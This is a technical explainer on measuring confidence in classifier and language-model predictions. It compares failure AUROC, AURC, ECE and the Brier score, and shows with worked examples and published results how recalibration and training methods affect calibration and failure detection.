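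The best score also changes when some errors cause greater losses than others. A prediction with a 95% chance of being correct and a loss of 50 if wrong has an expected loss of 2.5. One with an 80% chance and a loss of 2 if wrong has an expected loss of 0.4. If all correct answers are worth the same and all rejections carry the same loss, the system should accept the less certain prediction first. Ranking by the probability of being correct still gives the best failure AUROC, but it no longer minimizes expected loss.

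### Which number to report

The right metric depends on whether the systems being compared make the same predictions, how many predictions the user will accept, and whether some errors are worse than others.

| Purpose | What to report |
|---|---|
| Compare scores for the same predictions | Failure AUROC, which gives the same order as AUGRC |
| Compare systems with different accuracy when the coverage is undecided and every incoming case counts | AUGRC, with accuracy and failure AUROC beside it |
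| Compare systems when the user will keep only the most confident predictions | AURC, with the part of the risk-coverage curve at low coverages |
| Compare separation between tasks with very different error rates | Failure AUROC, or normalised AURC if confident failures matter most |
| Assess a system with a fixed coverage | Selective risk at that coverage |
| Assess a system whose errors have different costs | The average cost of accepted errors per incoming case at each coverage, and how the costs were chosen |

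When two risk-coverage curves cross, the plot is more informative than any of the area metrics, because readers can compare the systems at the coverage they intend to use. For AURC, it also helps to inspect the most confident failures by hand, since a few wrong labels among them can change which system scores better.

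## Testing calibration, and why it is a different property

Separation depends only on the order of a score's values. Calibration depends on the values themselves, so it applies only to scores that users read as probabilities. Such a score is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it takes,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid g(x) = p) = p.$$

A single prediction can't show whether a model is calibrated. If a weather service forecasts an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace calibration to meteorology and note that testing it takes a large and varied set of forecasts.

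This definition covers only the confidence in the chosen answer. Silva Filho and colleagues call it confidence calibration and warn that it is much weaker than calibration of the full list of class probabilities. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs "ape" and 100 "bear", always with a confidence of 0.7, and gets 80 of the "ape" labels and 60 of the "bear" labels right. It is correct on 140 of 200 photographs, or 70%, so the scores are calibrated by this definition, although they are too low for "ape" and too high for "bear". A confidence scoring function gives only one number per prediction, so only the weaker definition applies to it.

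### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

On most test sets, few predictions share exactly the same score, so a researcher first sorts them into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points of a calibrated score lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, and a point above it indicates underconfidence. Silva Filho and colleagues use a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so this bin's point lies above the diagonal.

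The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence. With $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The ten ape-and-bear photographs from the first section, three of which the classifier gets wrong, fall into five bins of width 0.1:

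| Softmax response | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9, up to 1.0 | 4 | 0.958 | 0.75 | 0.208 |
| above 0.8, up to 0.9 | 2 | 0.870 | 1.00 | 0.130 |
| above 0.7, up to 0.8 | 1 | 0.770 | 1.00 | 0.230 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.7 | 2 | 0.660 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| above 0.5, up to 0.6 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.00 | 0.550 |

Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.219. Two of the photographs have scores of exactly 0.90 and 0.70, and counting each in the higher bin instead of the lower one would raise the ECE to 0.229. In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) state which edge belongs to each bin because several of the language models they tested often gave probabilities exactly on an edge.

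### How bins can hide error

The width of the bins matters more than their edges. For the ten photographs, the ECE is 0.121 with bins of width 0.2, 0.219 with bins of width 0.1, and 0.319 if each photograph has its own bin. Merging two bins never raises the ECE. If one is overconfident and the other underconfident, their errors partly cancel, and if both err in the same direction, the ECE stays the same.

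Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds five predictions, each with a confidence of 0.7. The accuracy in that bin can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so it differs from 0.7 by at least 0.1, and the average gap is 0.17. With 500 predictions in the bin, the average gap falls to about 0.016. The ECE of 0.319 for the photographs is therefore weak evidence about calibration, because a bin with one prediction always has an accuracy of 0 or 1. Readers need to know the number of bins and the size of the test set to interpret an ECE.

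### Two scores on the same ten predictions

Suppose a model makes ten predictions, seven correct and three wrong, and we compare two confidence scores for them. The first is 0.7 for every prediction. The second is 0.52 for each correct prediction and 0.51 for each wrong one.

| | Constant score | Near-constant score |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the seven correct predictions | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Confidence of the three wrong predictions | 0.70 | 0.51 |
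| Failure AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ECE, one bin for all predictions | 0 | 0.183 |
| ECE, each value treated separately | 0 | 0.489 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.239 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but does not separate failures from correct predictions, like score B in the first section. The near-constant score separates them perfectly, like score A.

The ECE of the near-constant score shows how much a bin can hide. Its confidence is 0.48 too low on the correct predictions and 0.51 too high on the failures. Treating the two values separately adds up the errors:

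$$0.7 \times 0.48 + 0.3 \times 0.51 = 0.336 + 0.153 = 0.489.$$

Both values fall between 0.5 and 0.6, so ten equal-width bins put all the predictions in the same bin, where the second error is subtracted from the first to give 0.183. A diagram with these bins would show one point, with a confidence of 0.517 and an accuracy of 0.7. It would not show that the score separates every failure from the correct predictions.

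The constant score is an old example from weather forecasting. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that an event's long-run frequency is always a reliable forecast, even if it gives little information about a particular day. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the same example for language models, so they report AUROC as well as ECE.

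Scores that vary little are also common in practice. Wang and colleagues asked three small open models to answer mathematics questions and state their confidence. All three mostly stated one of a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and gave a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their responses.

### What the Brier score measures

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with the outcome $z$ equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a failure. The constant score misses by 0.3 on seven predictions and by 0.7 on three, so its Brier score is

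$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.210.$$

The near-constant score has errors of 0.48 and 0.51, which give a Brier score of 0.239. Lower is better, so the constant score does better on this measure, even though only the near-constant score separates the failures from the correct predictions.

To see why, split the Brier score into two parts. Let $c$ be the share of correct predictions among those with score $s$. The difference $s - z$ equals $(s - c) + (c - z)$, and the second bracket averages zero among predictions with the same score. The cross term in the square therefore vanishes, which leaves

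$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,(s-c)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,c(1-c)}_{\text{refinement loss}}.$$

The calibration loss is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the actual share of correct predictions. The refinement loss measures how much each group of predictions with the same score mixes correct predictions and failures. It is zero if every group contains only correct predictions or only failures, and it doesn't depend on which score each group has.

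| Score | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Near-constant, 0.52 and 0.51 | 0.239 | 0 | 0.239 |
| Same order, 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Reversed, 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.249 | 0 | 0.249 |

All of the constant score's loss is refinement loss, and all of the near-constant score's loss is calibration loss. The Brier score adds the two, so it doesn't show which one caused a bad result. The score in the third row has the same perfect separation as the one in the second, but its values are further apart, so its Brier score is lower than the constant score's.

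In the last row, correct predictions score 0.51 and failures score 0.52, so the failure AUROC is 0. The refinement loss is still zero, because each score value is given only to correct predictions or only to failures, and the Brier score rises by only 0.01. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that a score can separate correct predictions from wrong ones and still rank the wrong ones higher. Low refinement loss shows that the score carries information about failures, but a measure such as failure AUROC is needed to check that failures get lower scores.

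### Other names and other splits

Meteorologists often split the refinement loss again. With acc for the overall accuracy,

$$\mathbb{E}\,c(1-c) = \text{acc}(1-\text{acc}) - \text{Var}(c).$$

The first term on the right, uncertainty, is the Brier score of a constant score equal to the accuracy. The second, resolution, is the variance of the group accuracies. For the ten predictions, uncertainty is 0.21 with any score, while resolution is 0 for the constant score and 0.21 for the near-constant one.

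The names vary between authors. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) calls the refinement loss "sharpness" and uses "refinement" for the variance of the scores. Bröcker mentions "sharpness" as another name for resolution. Readers comparing results from two papers should check the formulas, because a high value under the same name can be good in one paper and bad in the other.

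Hebling Vieira also rearranges a different split, which compares the means, the standard deviations and the correlation of scores and outcomes. With $\mu$ for a mean, $\sigma$ for a standard deviation and $\sigma_{sz}$ for the covariance,

$$\text{Brier score} = (\sigma_s - \sigma_z)^2 + 2(\sigma_s\sigma_z - \sigma_{sz}) + (\mu_s - \mu_z)^2.$$

For the near-constant score, the three terms are 0.206, 0 and 0.033. The score varies far too little, correlates perfectly with the outcomes, and has too low an average. The constant score gets 0.210, 0 and 0. Its middle term is also zero, because the score never varies. This version helps diagnose why a probability is poor, but a zero middle term doesn't show that a score separates failures from correct predictions.

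### Proper scoring rules in general

A scoring rule assigns a loss based on the stated probability and the outcome. It is strictly proper if only stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper rule splits in the same way. Write $L(s, c)$ for the expected loss from stating $s$ when the true probability is $c$. Then

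$$\mathbb{E}\,L(s,c) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(s,c) - L(c,c)] + \mathbb{E}\,L(c,c).$$

The first term on the right is the extra loss from using $s$ as the score instead of $c$. It measures calibration because strict propriety makes it positive unless $s = c$. The second term is the loss that would remain if the score were $c$, and it corresponds to refinement. The proof holds for any finite number of possible outcomes, not only correct and wrong.

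The constant score also does better than the near-constant score under log loss, as it does under squared error. The constant score gets 0.611, all of it refinement loss, and the near-constant score gets 0.672, all of it calibration loss. Bröcker warns that if at least one of two scores is uncalibrated, better resolution in one may not make up for its worse calibration, even when it contains all the information in the other, as the near-constant score does here.

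Proper scoring rules can also rank the same two calibrated scores differently. Suppose half of 100 predictions are correct. Score X gives 0.8 to 50 predictions and 0.2 to the other 50. Score Y gives 1 to 15 predictions, 0 to another 15 and 0.5 to the remaining 70.

| Calibrated score | Brier score | Log loss | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Y: 1, 0.5 and 0 | 0.175 | 0.485 | 0.755 |

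X does better on the Brier score and the failure AUROC, while Y does better on the log loss, because the log loss rewards certainty more. Bröcker expected metrics to disagree in this way whenever neither confidence score contains all the information in the other.

### Grouping loss

Refinement loss has two causes. The score may lump together predictions that the input could have told apart, or the inputs may simply not determine which predictions are right. As before, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the prediction for input $x$ is correct. For the Brier score,

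$$\mathbb{E}\,c(1-c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,(c-\eta)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\eta(1-\eta)}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

In the earlier example, half the inputs are easy and half are hard, and the classifier is right on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. A constant score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but has a refinement loss of 0.21. Of this, 0.04 is grouping loss, since each input's true probability of a correct prediction differs from 0.7 by 0.2, and the other 0.17 is irreducible. A score of 0.9 for easy inputs and 0.5 for hard ones is also perfectly calibrated, but it has no grouping loss and reaches an AUROC of 0.738, the best possible in this example.

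*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a calibrated score is the same for inputs whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The paper describes grouping loss as the information lost when a score compresses the input into one number. *Beyond calibration* (2022) notes that the split also works for the confidence in the top class, because a prediction is either right or wrong.

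Grouping loss is harder to measure than ECE. Estimating refinement loss needs only scores and failure labels, but separating it into grouping and irreducible loss also requires an estimate of $\eta$, which researchers rarely know. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) instead uses the two-part split for confidence, partly because it is easier to estimate. This split is enough for choosing between scores on the same predictions, because the irreducible loss is the same for every score, so a difference in refinement loss is a difference in grouping loss.

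### Why a proper rule doesn't answer either question alone

A low Brier score or log loss means a probability is useful overall. Jaeger and colleagues object that, in failure detection, these scores mix ranking with calibration and can obscure which of the two a given use requires. The Brier score in their comparison is the multiclass form, which sums squared errors over all classes, so it also depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the answers it didn't choose.

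Treating a proper scoring rule as a test of calibration is equally misleading. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, state that the Brier score and the log loss measure calibration and resolution together. In their title, "discrimination" refers to measures of yes-or-no decisions, such as precision and recall, and "ranking" refers to measures such as AUROC. Many other papers use "discrimination" for what AUROC measures.

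### Are the two requirements independent?

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate calibration and ranking with a sketch of a hypothetical classifier and describe the two requirements as "entirely independent of each other". The constant and near-constant scores support part of this claim, since each fully meets one requirement and fails the other. But full independence would also mean that knowing one property tells us nothing about the other, which is false in two ways.

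First, a calibrated score that isn't constant must have a failure AUROC above 0.5. Let $m(s)$ be the share of predictions with score $s$, and let $a$ be the accuracy, strictly between 0 and 1. In a calibrated score, a share $s$ of the predictions with score $s$ is correct, so the distributions of the score among correct predictions and among failures are

$$f_1(s) = \frac{s\,m(s)}{a}, \qquad f_0(s) = \frac{(1-s)\,m(s)}{1-a}.$$

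Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} = \frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

This ratio rises with $s$. For any two values $s > t$ that the score takes, it follows that

$$f_1(s)\,f_0(t) > f_1(t)\,f_0(s).$$

The left side is the probability that a random correct prediction scores $s$ and a random failure scores $t$. The right side is the probability that the correct prediction scores $t$ and the failure scores $s$. Therefore, when the two scores differ, the correct prediction is more likely to have the higher one. Ties count as one half, so the failure AUROC is above 0.5.

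The values of a calibrated score even determine its AUROC. They equal the true probabilities of their groups, so the earlier formula for the best attainable AUROC applies with the scores in place of $\eta$. For two random predictions with scores $s$ and $s'$,

$$\text{failure AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|s-s'|}{4a(1-a)}.$$

A calibrated score that gives 0.71 to half of the predictions and 0.69 to the rest has an AUROC of only 0.512. Calibration guarantees some separation between correct and incorrect predictions, but the separation is small unless the scores are well spread out.

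*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) shows that an ROC curve is concave, meaning it never bends upwards, exactly when the chance of a positive outcome never falls as the score rises. A calibrated score meets this condition by definition. A stricter threshold raised the selective risk for the ten photographs, but with a calibrated score this can happen only through chance in the test sample.

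Second, a calibrated score that perfectly separates correct predictions from failures can only take the values 0 and 1. Perfect separation means that no correct prediction has the same score as a failure, so the predictions at each value are either all correct or all failures. The share of correct predictions at that value is therefore 1 or 0, and calibration requires the score to equal that share.

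The softmax response can't meet this standard when the classifier makes mistakes, because the largest of $K$ class probabilities is never below $1/K$. Jaeger and colleagues mention this limit in the caption to their sketch. With two classes and an accuracy of 70%, a calibrated softmax response separates failures best when it scores 40% of the predictions at 1, all of them correct, and the other 60% at 0.5, half of them correct. Its failure AUROC is then 0.786. With ten classes and the same accuracy, the maximum is 0.976, because the score can fall to 0.1. A softmax response that exceeds the maximum for its accuracy and number of classes must be miscalibrated.

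These results describe a large population. In a small test set, a calibrated score can have an AUROC below 0.5 by chance.

### What a mapping of the score can repair

If a score separates well but its values are wrong, a researcher can replace each value with a better one. Mapping 0.52 to 1 and 0.51 to 0 turns the near-constant score into a perfect probability, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0. No mapping can make the constant score separate failures from correct predictions, because any function of 0.7 gives all ten predictions the same number, and the failure AUROC stays at 0.5.

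Bröcker's results show that this asymmetry holds generally. A forecast computed from another forecast can't have more resolution than the original. The mapping with the lowest expected loss replaces each score with the actual share of correct predictions among those with that score. This removes the calibration loss but not the grouping loss. Reducing the grouping loss requires going back to the input or to other information from the model.

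A mapping can still change the order of values that already differ. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) states that a strictly increasing mapping leaves the ROC curve unchanged. A mapping that reverses the order turns an AUROC of 0 into 1, and would repair the score that gives correct predictions 0.51 and failures 0.52.

The standard pool-adjacent-violators method can also change the failure AUROC, because it merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher score has the lower accuracy. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explain that this replaces the ROC curve with the smallest concave curve above it. For the earlier ordering C C C W C C W C C W, the method gives 1 to the first three predictions, 2/3 to the next six and 0 to the last, which raises the failure AUROC from 0.714 to 0.810.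 This gain comes from fitting and measuring on the same ten predictions, so it isn't a reason to expect a similar gain on new data.

In practice, a researcher must estimate the mapping from labelled examples, and standard methods may not achieve what is possible in principle.

### Calibration and separation in current medical models

Madrid-García and colleagues tested nine setups of language and decision models in October 2026. Some were "System One" models, which take a case and a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer without generating text. The others stated their probabilities in writing. The tests used 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish medical examinations, in Spanish and English, and 52 case descriptions with a list of candidate diagnoses that included the right one.

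The table shows selected results. ECE uses ten bins, and the brackets contain 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case descriptions | Microsoft-Decision-1 | 40.4% | 0.331 | 0.811 (0.679–0.922) |
| Case descriptions | Clef | 59.6% | 0.066 | 0.800 (0.668–0.899) |
| Examination, English | Microsoft-Decision-1 | 86.0% | 0.073 | 0.933 (0.891–0.966) |
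| Examination, English | Gemma 4 12B | 82.6% | 0.063 | 0.587 (0.467–0.702) |
| Examination, English | GPT-6 Luna | 97.7% | 0.062 | not estimated |

On the case descriptions, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Clef separated their correct and wrong answers about equally well, but Microsoft-Decision-1's ECE was five times Clef's. Its average confidence was 0.730, although it was right only 40.4% of the time. The 0.327 difference accounts for almost all of its ECE, so its probabilities were too high nearly everywhere. Subtracting 0.327 from every probability would remove the average excess without changing the AUROC.

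The unadjusted probabilities would mislead a clinic that accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.90. Microsoft-Decision-1 had 15 answers at or above that threshold, and four were wrong. Clef had only five, and all were correct.

With 52 cases, both AUROC intervals are wide, so the study can't show that the two models separate failures from correct predictions equally well. The ECE values are also rough because the ten bins average about five cases each, and chance alone can produce gaps larger than Clef's 0.066. Chance is unlikely to explain Microsoft-Decision-1's 0.331.

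The English examination questions are firmer evidence that ECE doesn't measure how well a model's probabilities separate its errors from its correct predictions. Microsoft-Decision-1 and Gemma 4 12B had similar accuracy and similar ECE on these questions, but their AUROC values were 0.933 and 0.587. The intervals for these values don't overlap, and Gemma's includes 0.5. Someone choosing between the two models by ECE would pick Gemma, even though its probabilities may be no better than chance at identifying its errors.

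GPT-6 Luna made only four errors on the English questions, too few for the study to report an AUROC, which it does only for models with at least five correct and five wrong answers. GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's larger model, made one error in each language. Average calibration can still be measured with so few errors. GPT-6 Luna was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.914 and an accuracy of 97.7%.

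The published counts give a lower bound on GPT-6 Luna's separation in this sample. All 127 English answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 were correct, and the four errors were among the 45 answers below that level. At least 127 of the 168 correct answers therefore scored above every error, so the failure AUROC is at least 0.756. With only four errors, one confident mistake on a new set of questions could change that figure considerably, so a useful estimate would need harder questions or many more of them.

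## Whether improving calibration improves separation

Applying a strictly increasing function to a confidence score can fully correct its calibration, but it can't change how well the score separates failures from correct predictions. Methods that create ties, reorder predictions or retrain the classifier can improve or worsen separation.

### Mappings that keep the order

Applying a strictly increasing function $\phi$ to every score preserves the order of the scores and any ties, since $\phi(g_i) > \phi(g_j)$ exactly when $g_i > g_j$. The failure AUROC depends only on how pairs of scores compare, so it does not change. The system also accepts the same predictions at any given coverage, so the risk-coverage curve, AURC and AUGRC are also unchanged.

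Take the earlier classifier that is right on 90% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones, with half the inputs of each kind. Suppose its score is 0.99 for easy inputs and 0.90 for hard ones. Treating each value separately, the ECE is

$$0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.245.$$

Mapping 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.90 to 0.5 reduces the ECE to 0, but the failure AUROC is 0.738 before and after.

### Mappings with flat steps

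Some recalibration methods give different scores the same new value. Histogram binning sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. We can put the five highest scores for the ten ape-and-bear photographs in one bin and the five lowest in another. The classifier is right on four of the first five and three of the last five, so the new scores are 0.8 and 0.6. On these ten photographs, the ECE falls from 0.219 to 0, but the failure AUROC also falls, from 0.714 to 0.619, because ten of the 21 pairs are now ties. Any threshold now accepts none, five or all ten of the photographs, so the user also loses most of the choice of coverage.

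Isotonic regression, which the pool-adjacent-violators method computes, also has flat steps, but only where accuracy fell as confidence rose in the fitting data. On the same photographs, it raises the AUROC to 0.833.

The AUROC counts a tied pair as half of a correctly ordered one. On new data, a flat step therefore removes half a pair from the count for each correctly ordered pair it ties and adds half a pair for each wrongly ordered one. This lowers the AUROC whenever the original score ranked the predictions inside the step better than chance.

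Rabanser and Papernot are inconsistent about whether histogram binning preserves the order of predictions. They first state that histogram binning and isotonic regression both preserve it and so leave the accepted set unchanged. They later advise against histogram binning, correctly noting that it destroys the order within each bin, and cite experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which it consistently lowered the AUROC.

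### Temperature scaling can reorder inputs

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$ before softmax, and researchers usually choose $T$ on held-out data. It never changes the predicted class. Because it has only one parameter, it is easy to mistake for an increasing mapping of the softmax response. With two classes it is one, because the response depends only on the gap between the two logits. With three or more classes, it can change which of two inputs scores higher:

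| Logits | Softmax response, $T = 1$ | Softmax response, $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −17 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.787 | 0.576 |

To see why, let $z_*$ be the largest logit. Rabanser and Papernot write the softmax response as

$$s_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne *} e^{-(z_* - z_j)/T}}.$$

The sum has one term for each losing class. The first input has one losing class with a logit close to the top, and the second has two with logits further below it. Raising $T$ increases the weight of the lower logits relative to the closer ones, and the two inputs swap order at $T = 1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44. At very low temperatures, the order depends only on the gap between the top two logits, which is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. At very high temperatures, it depends on the gap between the top logit and the average logit, which is 7 for the first and 1.33 for the second.

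Temperature scaling reverses the confidence ranking of two inputs whenever the temperature at which they tie lies between 1 and the chosen $T$, and small changes to the logits don't prevent this. Rabanser and Papernot argue that it can reorder only a "vanishingly small subset of inputs", because two inputs tie only at isolated temperatures, but a pair need not tie at $T$ itself to have changed order. How many pairs flip depends on the classifier and the data.

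In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu and colleagues measured how temperature scaling affects the failure AUROC, in percent. They fitted the temperature once on held-out data, as a user would, and once on the test set, which they say gives the best temperature for detecting failures.

| Images and network | No scaling | Fitted on held-out data | Fitted on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 90.76 | 89.15 | 90.88 |
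| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.24 | 92.30 | 93.47 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.87 | 91.05 | 93.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 85.00 | 84.66 | 85.01 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 87.75 | 87.55 | 87.77 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.46 | 85.82 | 86.48 |

Fitting the temperature on held-out data lowered the AUROC in all six cases, by up to 1.8 points. Even the temperature chosen on the test set raised it by at most 0.24 points. Rabanser and Papernot cite Galil and colleagues (2023), who found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, though they describe such gains as small. Both results are possible because changing the order of the confidence scores can help or hurt. A temperature above 1 can also raise the measured AUROC by breaking ties caused by rounding.

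### Training methods that improve calibration

Retraining can change the scores, their order and the predictions themselves. Zhu and colleagues tested whether training methods known to improve calibration also help to detect failures. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, and one on ImageNet. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a slightly lower one and spreads the rest over all classes.
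- Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels.
- Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well.
- CS-KD penalises differences between the outputs for images of the same class.
- The L1 penalty discourages large logits.

The methods improved calibration. On CIFAR-10, for example, mixup reduced the ECE of ResNet110, a 110-layer network, from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss reduced it to 1.60%. But all five methods lowered the average failure AUROC of all four networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for ResNet110, in percent except for AURC, which is multiplied by 1,000. FPR95 is the share of failures accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions.

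| Training | Failure AUROC | AURC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.76 | 9.94 | 45.01 |
| Focal loss | 90.70 | 10.70 | 45.85 |
| L1 penalty | 87.19 | 14.21 | 45.71 |
| Mixup | 86.93 | 15.05 | 41.18 |
| CS-KD | 85.89 | 18.02 | 43.98 |
| Label smoothing | 81.89 | 24.50 | 44.76 |

The differences were smaller on CIFAR-100. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests for their later paper, label smoothing lowered the AUROC by 0.7 to 2.5 points, depending on the network. Focal loss reduced the ECE of a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 from 8.00% to 1.35%, while its AUROC barely changed, from 86.20 to 86.07. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, focal loss slightly outperformed ordinary training this time, so its slightly worse result in the table is probably noise.

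Each retrained network makes different errors, so AUGRC, where lower is better, is the better measure for comparing them. Label smoothing also does harm by this measure. With the later paper's figures for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AUGRC rises from 6.9 per 1,000 predictions with ordinary training to 12.6 with label smoothing. Mixup raises it to 8.3 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, however, mixup increases accuracy from 73% to about 75% and improves AUGRC from 65 to 60, although AUROC falls slightly. Zhu and colleagues' verdict that calibration methods are "useless or harmful" therefore holds for mixup's effect on separation, but someone choosing a whole system for CIFAR-100 could still prefer the network trained with mixup.

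### Where label smoothing does its damage

On ResNet110, label smoothing mostly disturbs the top of the ranking. It lowers AUROC by 8.9 points compared with ordinary training but leaves FPR95 almost unchanged. At the FPR95 threshold and all looser ones, both networks accept at least 95% of correct predictions, so their ROC curves differ by at most five points there. This part of the curve accounts for less than three points of the AUROC drop. The other six or more come from stricter thresholds, where label smoothing places more failures among the confident predictions. AURC gives those failures the most weight, which helps explain why it more than doubles.

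A user who rejects only the lowest-scoring predictions would hardly notice the difference, but one who accepts only the highest-scoring predictions would get many more errors.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of separation to how these methods reduce overconfidence. In their account, the methods lower confidence on all examples, including correct predictions, which erases information about which examples are hard. Lowering confidence doesn't by itself worsen separation, because an increasing mapping could lower every score without changing the order. The loss must come from compressing or mixing scores that the ordinary network kept apart. In their later paper, Zhu and colleagues compared predictions made at about 0.95 confidence by networks trained with and without label smoothing, and concluded that label smoothing had increased the grouping loss.

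They also report that label smoothing and mixup worsen the ECE computed on correct predictions alone. This is weaker evidence because accuracy in that group is 100% by construction. The measure therefore penalises any confidence below 1, and even a perfectly calibrated score does badly on it unless it is always 1.

The compression could come from the loss function. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The training loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly these values, which requires a gap of $\ln 91 \approx 4.5$ between the top logit and each of the others. The loss therefore pushes every training image toward the same gap, whereas with ordinary labels a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the gap for easy images can keep growing beyond the gap for hard ones.

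Label smoothing doesn't have to cause this problem in principle. Write $q_{\max}$ for the true probability of the most likely class, $\alpha$ for the amount of smoothing and $K$ for the number of classes. A network that fitted the smoothed probabilities perfectly on all inputs would have a softmax response of

$$(1-\alpha)\,q_{\max} + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

This rises with $q_{\max}$, so smoothing would not change the order. Real networks learn from a limited set of images, usually with one label each, and can fit nearly all of those labels.

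### Training that improves both properties

Zhu and colleagues stress that calibration can improve without making separation worse. They noticed that late in ordinary training, test accuracy kept rising while the failure AUROC fell. They looked for a remedy in "flat minima", settings of the network's weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. They reason that a correct prediction stays correct under such changes if its class leads by a wide margin, so a flat minimum should leave a larger confidence gap between correct predictions and failures.

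Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) are two ways of finding flat minima. SWA averages the network's weights over several points in training. SAM trains the network to perform well even after small changes to the weights in the direction that most increases the loss. The table compares their results with two from the calibration methods, all in percent.

| Images and network | Change to training | Failure AUROC | ECE |
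|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | Mixup | 90.76 → 86.93 | 4.14 → 2.97 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Focal loss | 86.20 → 86.07 | 8.00 → 1.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | SAM and SWA | 90.76 → 93.76 | 4.14 → 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | SAM and SWA | 85.00 → 87.24 | 15.71 → 3.41 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | SWA alone | 87.75 → 89.23 | 7.19 → 7.61 |

In the last row, separation improves while calibration gets slightly worse. So a change in ECE doesn't reliably predict even whether AUROC rises or falls.

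The combined method also raised ResNet110's average AUROC from 79.45 to 84.72 across 15 kinds of corruption of the CIFAR-10 test images, such as noise, blur and fog. These results support using flat minima, but they don't establish that wider margins are the reason for the improvement, since both techniques also tended to make the classifiers more accurate.

### Calibrating classes separately

A recalibration method can improve separation if it uses information that the score leaves out. The predicted class is the simplest example. The classifier described earlier always has a confidence of 0.7 but gets 80% of its "ape" labels and 60% of its "bear" labels right. If we calibrate each predicted class separately, "ape" gets 0.8, "bear" gets 0.6, and the failure AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.619.

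In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) developed a method of this kind and used it to dispute Zhu and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that suitable calibration can benefit failure detection "in certain tasks". Their method measures average confidence minus accuracy for each class, then gives overconfident and underconfident classes different temperatures. On ImageNet, it reduced the ECE of the ConvMixer network from 17.4% to 0.8%, while a single temperature reduced it only to 8.9%. They also report that the method improved failure detection on risk-coverage curves.

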